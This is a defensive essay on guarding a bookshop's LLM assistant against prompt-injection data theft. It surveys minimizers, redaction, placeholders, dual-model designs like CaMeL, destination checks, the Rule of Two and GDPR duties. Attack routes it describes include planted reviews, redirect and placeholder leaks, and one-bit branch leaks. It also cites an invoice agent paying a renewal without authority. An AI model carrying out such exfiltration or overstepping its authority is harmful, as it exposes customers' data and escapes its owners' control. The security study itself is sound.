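*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to limit the data an attacker can reach. The agent talks to an outside party, such as a film recommendation service, on a user's behalf. Before the conversation starts, one model (the minimizer) reads the user's task and profile and picks the fields that the task requires. A second model then holds the conversation with access to only those fields. The outside party's messages never reach the minimizer, so a successful attack on the second model can expose only the fields the minimizer passed on. If the outside party asks for more, the agent can refer the request to the user.

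They tested this on 20 invented people, each with up to 26 fields of personal data, from phone number to mental health. The attacker added a pretext to each question, such as a claim that aliens had invaded and would attack the Earth unless the agent answered. The table shows results under attack on the easier part of the test. "Protected" is the proportion of inappropriate questions that got no correct answer, and "shared" is the proportion of appropriate questions that got a correct answer.

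| Model (2023–2024) | Protected, one model | Protected, AirGapAgent | Shared, one model | Shared, AirGapAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 45.2% | 96.7% | 98.2% | 87.3% |
| Gemini Pro | 37.6% | 92.0% | 98.7% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4 | 31.4% | 86.8% | 100% | 88.9% |
| Mistral Large | 34.8% | 90.9% | 96.4% | 89.6% |

The last two columns show the minimizer's drawback, which is that it sometimes withholds a field that the task needs. Gemini Ultra also labelled which fields were appropriate to share, so its own figures may overstate its performance. Its protection under attack was 84.2% when the test included all the fields and tasks and the agent had to answer questions in its own words.

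The minimizer also needs a precise description of the task. When the description mentioned only a recommendation, and not a film for tonight, protection in the film task fell from 95.7% to 50.0%, even though the outsider asked questions without a pretext. A shop can avoid this kind of error by writing its field lists by hand. Bagdasarian and colleagues argue that fixed rules can't keep up with a growing range of tasks. That is a fair point about a general assistant, but a weaker one about a bookshop with five or six kinds of request.

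Field lists don't help with free text. A customer's delivery notes might say she is in hospital until Friday and ask the courier to leave parcels next door. In *SD-RAG*, Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) had one language model redact such passages before a second model used the text to answer a question. The redacting model follows short rules, such as "hide the names of patients", and never reads the user's question, so a direct injection in the question can't override the rules.

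One test compared two redaction methods with a single prompt that contained the rules, the documents and the question. The privacy score is the share of relevant rules that an answer follows. Under attack, it was 0.20 for the single prompt and 0.78 for the better redaction method. Without an attack, that method lowered the completeness of answers from 0.69 to 0.60. It also needs at least two model calls. The evidence is thin, since the test used one handwritten attack, two small models and 20 invented articles.

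SD-RAG also assumes that the documents contain no injections, so on its own it does not protect against a planted review. The bookshop could still use the method on its delivery notes, as long as the redacting model reads only the shop's own records and never the reviews.

For some data, the shop can give the model a reference instead of the value. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes this for access keys. The model names the service it wants to use, and ordinary code adds the key to the request, but only if the request goes to that service's registered address. Kenney and colleagues tested their own company's product, and all 16 checks gave the expected result. They think this approach reduces the problem of prompt injection but does not solve it, because an agent that never sees the key can still request a harmful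 action.

The same method suits the customer's address. To get a delivery estimate, the assistant would pass on only a product number, and the shop's code would add her postcode and contact the courier. When she asks where her parcel is going, the model would write a placeholder, and the web page would fill in the address when it displays the reply. The code must not fill in the placeholder inside a link, because an injection could then leak the address even though the model never received it.

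The system also needs to remove old material from the context. Willison describes a pattern from *Design Patterns* that removes content once it is no longer needed in the conversation. If a courier's reply contained the customer's street, the shop could delete that reply from the context before she asked her next question.

The purchases are harder to remove because the recommendations depend on them. The shop can leave out books on health, religion and sexuality, which would keep the epilepsy guide out of the context, but a planted review could still expose the other eleven titles.

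### Enforcing access in the database

Many applications connect to their database through one account that can read every record, and rely on the program to request only the right ones. If the program is a language model, an injection can make it request other customers' records. The remedy is to run each query under the logged-in customer's identity. The bookshop's order tool would then not take a customer number as an argument, and the database would return only that customer's rows, whatever the model requested.

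OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends checking permission at the resource and issuing credentials that expire quickly and cover only the current task. It also distinguishes access from authority. In its example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription is about to lapse and pays to renew it. The supplier and the amount are within the agent's limits, but nobody gave it the authority to sign a contract.

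The main drawback of this measure is the engineering work, though customers also lose some convenience. For example, a customer could no longer ask about a parcel that her sister had ordered for her. The measure offers less protection when the assistant serves the shop's staff, who have good reasons to open many customers' records. It also leaves the customer's own record exposed to an indirect injection.

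### Restricting where data can go

An allow-list checks only the destination, so it can fail if a permitted site passes requests on, as a Microsoft service did in EchoLeak. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives the example of a link to a trusted site that immediately redirects the browser elsewhere. The shop's software therefore has to check every address in the chain or refuse redirects.

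A general assistant can't work with a short list of sites, so OpenAI lets ChatGPT open an address automatically only if an independent crawler has already found that exact address on the public web. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, so its index would not include an address that ends in a customer's postcode. If an address isn't in the index, ChatGPT tries another site or shows the user a warning.

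This blocks the simplest route, but a determined attacker might still get data out by publishing many ordinary pages in advance and making the agent open them in an order that encodes the data. OpenAI claims only that the check prevents quiet leaks through the address itself, and treats it as one of several defenses.

The bookshop can be stricter than either because its assistant only has to recommend books the shop sells. The model can return product numbers, which the web page uses to build links and load covers from the shop's own server. The page shows everything else as plain text, so customers can't click a web address in the answer and the browser doesn't load it as an image. Customers lose links to authors' websites and outside reviews. An attacker can still get the assistant to display an address and hope the customer types it in.

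### One model plans, another reads

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into two models: a planner, which receives the user's request and can call tools, and a reader, which handles all text from outside. To get information from a review, the planner sends the reader a question, and the software stores the answer under a name such as "summary". The planner can then have the software display "summary" without seeing its contents. An instruction in the review reaches only the reader, which has no tools to carry it out.

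The split stopped every reworded attack in Rahman and Kim's test, but the reader in that test had no access to the secret. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) works through a case where the reader has access. In the plan, the reader drafts a reply to an email using the user's private notes, and the planner sends the draft. An instruction in the email makes the reader quote the notes in its draft, so the attacker receives them without adding a step to the plan.

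CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, addresses this by tracking where each value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, introduced it as a break from two and a half years of very little progress. It works in four steps:

1. The planner reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, before anything from outside has arrived.
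2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and sends outside text to the reader when the program calls for it.
3. The interpreter attaches a label to every value, recording its source and who may receive it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against rules that the developer has written. According to TechSpot, it can then block the call or ask the user to confirm it.

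In the email case, the notes carry the label "private" and the email the label "public". *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* uses a simple rule for combining them. If private ranks above public, and the reader produces an answer *a* from the inputs *y*₁ to *yₙ*, then

label(*a*) = max(label(*y*₁), …, label(*yₙ*))

The draft is therefore private, even if the reader has reworded or encoded the notes, so a rule against sending private values to outsiders stops the draft from being sent to them.

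This rule also restricts harmless drafts, because the reply carries the private label whenever the reader had the notes, even if the reply used nothing from them. The developer then has to plan which inputs each question needs, or let the user approve exceptions.

According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), such designs guarantee that outside text can't add a tool call, as long as the reader's answers don't decide which steps run. This is because the software runs only calls that the planner wrote without seeing that text. Planted text can still supply false values inside those calls, such as the wrong recipient for a planned message, so CaMeL also needs the labels and rules.

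Labels on values also miss data that leaks through the plan's choices. Suppose a plan opens one public page if the customer has bought a medical book and another if she hasn't. Neither URL contains private data, but whoever runs the pages can tell which one was opened. CaMeL's strict mode also labels values according to the decisions that led to them. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that most systems of this kind tolerate a leak of at least one bit per run. One bit reveals very little of a customer's address, but it is enough to reveal whether she buys medical books.

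These guarantees make the system less flexible. The planner sets its plan before it receives any results, so it can't adjust when a publisher's page shows that the novel is the second of a trilogy. *The LLMbda Calculus* calls the fixed division between two models a rigid choice and notes that such systems often relax their guarantees to stay usable. This rigidity also kept CaMeL from completing some tasks in the comparison with Bhagwatkar and colleagues' sanitizer.

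Two looser versions let the planner learn something from outside text. In *Twin Agent* (2026), an exploring agent reads everything and passes only short hints to a safe agent that acts. The developer can allow longer hints for better results or shorter ones for better security. Twin Agent substantially reduced attack success on three benchmarks and preserved much of the original agent's usefulness. However, it has no formal guarantee, and a hint can still contain an instruction.

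Type-directed privilege separation, the method used in the shopping agent discussed earlier, lets only fixed types of data, such as a number or a choice from a list, pass from the reader to the planner. If the reader may return three scores from 1 to 5, a review can affect the planner in only 125 ways. A malicious review can still make a dull novel look exciting, but it can't pass along a request for the user's address because the scores contain no text. According to Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026), developers have to build the separation into each application, and agents sometimes fail because the fixed types left out context they needed.

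### The Rule of Two and human approval

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's three conditions for data theft into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three shouldn't act without supervision, such as a person's approval. The bookshop's assistant has all three, so the shop has to give one up:

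| Property given up | Change at the bookshop | What customers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | The assistant reads only what the shop's staff have written | Other readers' opinions |
| Private data | The assistant treats everyone as a visitor without an account | Personal recommendations |
| Changing or sending | No outside links, and no tools that send or write | Ordering through the chat, links to other sites |

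The travel assistant in Meta's example lacks most of the third property. It reads the web and uses the traveller's private data, but it asks for her approval before every booking or payment and opens only web addresses from trusted sources, not ones it has put together itself.

The rule covers changes to a system as well as theft, and Willison welcomed that addition. But he objected to a diagram that marked any combination of two properties as safe, because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without access to private data. A Meta researcher replied that access to any system that matters counts as the second property, and Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Willison still considers the rule the best practical advice available while no filter is reliable.

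Human approval is the weakest part of the scheme. Meta says its rule can fail when a user blindly confirms a warning, and OpenAI warns that frequent false alarms can train people to click through without thinking. Willison calls it unfair to leave security decisions to users. Neither Meta nor OpenAI reports how often people approve by habit, so a shop would have to measure this itself, for instance by counting how many customers confirm a harmless but nonsensical test request.

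The wording of the question probably matters too. OpenAI's guide for enterprises advises showing the proposed effect, the data concerned and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. A customer has more reason to stop at "Send your address and your last twelve purchases to this website?" than at "Allow the delivery tool?" The same guide points out that if the agent has already read a sensitive record, approving or refusing a message doesn't undo that, and the record may still leak another way. The software doesn't always need to ask the customer. When ChatGPT's check finds that a request would send out something from the conversation, it may block the request and tell the agent to find another route.

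### The bookshop assistant, redesigned

With these measures in place, the customer's request for a train novel would run as follows:

1. Overnight, a reader model with no tools and no customer data has gone through each book's reviews and publisher's description. For each book it has filled in a form with scores for pace, humour and bleakness, and up to three themes from a fixed list. The shop's code has rejected any form with other content.
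2. The customer logs in and asks for a novel. The code fetches her purchases under her own login, leaves out the sensitive categories and passes on neither her name nor her address.
3. A second model receives her request, the remaining purchases and the forms. It returns a few product numbers with a line about each.
4. The web page adds the titles, covers and links from the shop's catalogue and shows the model's own words as plain text.
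5. If she asks about delivery, the code sends her postcode to the courier and gives the model only a date.

The planted review now reaches only the reader, which holds no personal data. The reader runs overnight, so the customer doesn't wait for it, and the shop pays for one reading per book instead of one per request. Titles still pose a small risk, because publishers write them and the second model reads them.

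| Leak | After the redesign |
|---|---|
| Her name or address in a link, image or tool call | Ends, because the model has neither |
| Her purchases in an outside link or image | Ends, because the page builds every link |
| Another customer's orders | Ends, if the database rule is correct |
| Her health, guessed from the recommendations | Remains, but is less likely |
| Data that her own shopping agent passes on | Remains |
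| A theft from the shop's logs or the model's provider | Remains, with less data to take |

Someone can also still post fifty false reviews to raise a novel's scores and get it recommended, as was possible before language models existed.

Some recommendations get worse. If the customer asks for another book about epilepsy, the assistant may suggest the guide she already owns. If she wants something like her last novel but with a happier ending, the forms help only if they have a field for endings. The shop could let the reader answer such a question from the reviews and show her the reply directly in a box marked as a summary of reviews. That would bring back some nuance, but an attacker could plant a review that makes the box display a message telling her to call a fraudulent phone number.

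### The case for combining everything

A developer might object that this removes the reason for using a language model. Older recommenders already matched purchases with scores. Recommenders that use language models are better because they can connect a remark in a review with something the customer has read, which requires one model to have both texts.

The objection is right that the forms lose whatever their author didn't think to include, but the shop doesn't have to accept the leak. Under the Rule of Two, one model may read both the raw reviews and the purchases as long as it can't send anything out. The bookshop could skip the overnight reader, keep the rest of the redesign and lose very little quality.

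The lighter version depends on the shop having found every way data can leave. If a developer later adds a tool that emails reading lists to friends, an attacker can use it the same day through a planted review. In the stricter version, the review never reaches a model that has access to tools or purchases. The lighter version seems reasonable for an assistant that only displays books, and the stricter one for an assistant that can also order, write or send. How much the forms would harm the recommendations is an open question. Bagdasarian and colleagues, for example, counted the fields that their agent shared with a film service but did not assess whether the film was good.

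### What data-protection law asks

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a bookshop that is established in the EU or offers goods to people there. Three of its articles are directly relevant to the assistant.

Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. Giving the model a customer's address when the customer has asked for a novel is hard to justify under that rule, even if no one ever attacks. The same article requires the shop to be able to show that it complies.

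Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art, the cost and the nature of the data. It also mentions regular testing. It doesn't prescribe any product, and buying a firewall doesn't guarantee compliance. The NCSC has warned that prompt injection may never be fully fixed, so a shop that relied on a filter alone would have trouble arguing that it had considered the state of the art.

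Article 33 covers breaches, which include any unauthorised disclosure of personal data. The shop must notify the supervisory authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 generally requires the shop to tell the customers too.

The notification has to describe the breach, including, where possible, roughly how many people and records it affected. A shop couldn't work that out without a record of its assistant's links and tool calls. OpenAI's guide recommends logging who started each task, what the agent did and where it sent data. It also recommends redacting sensitive content, because a complete archive of customers' chats would be another store of personal data to protect.
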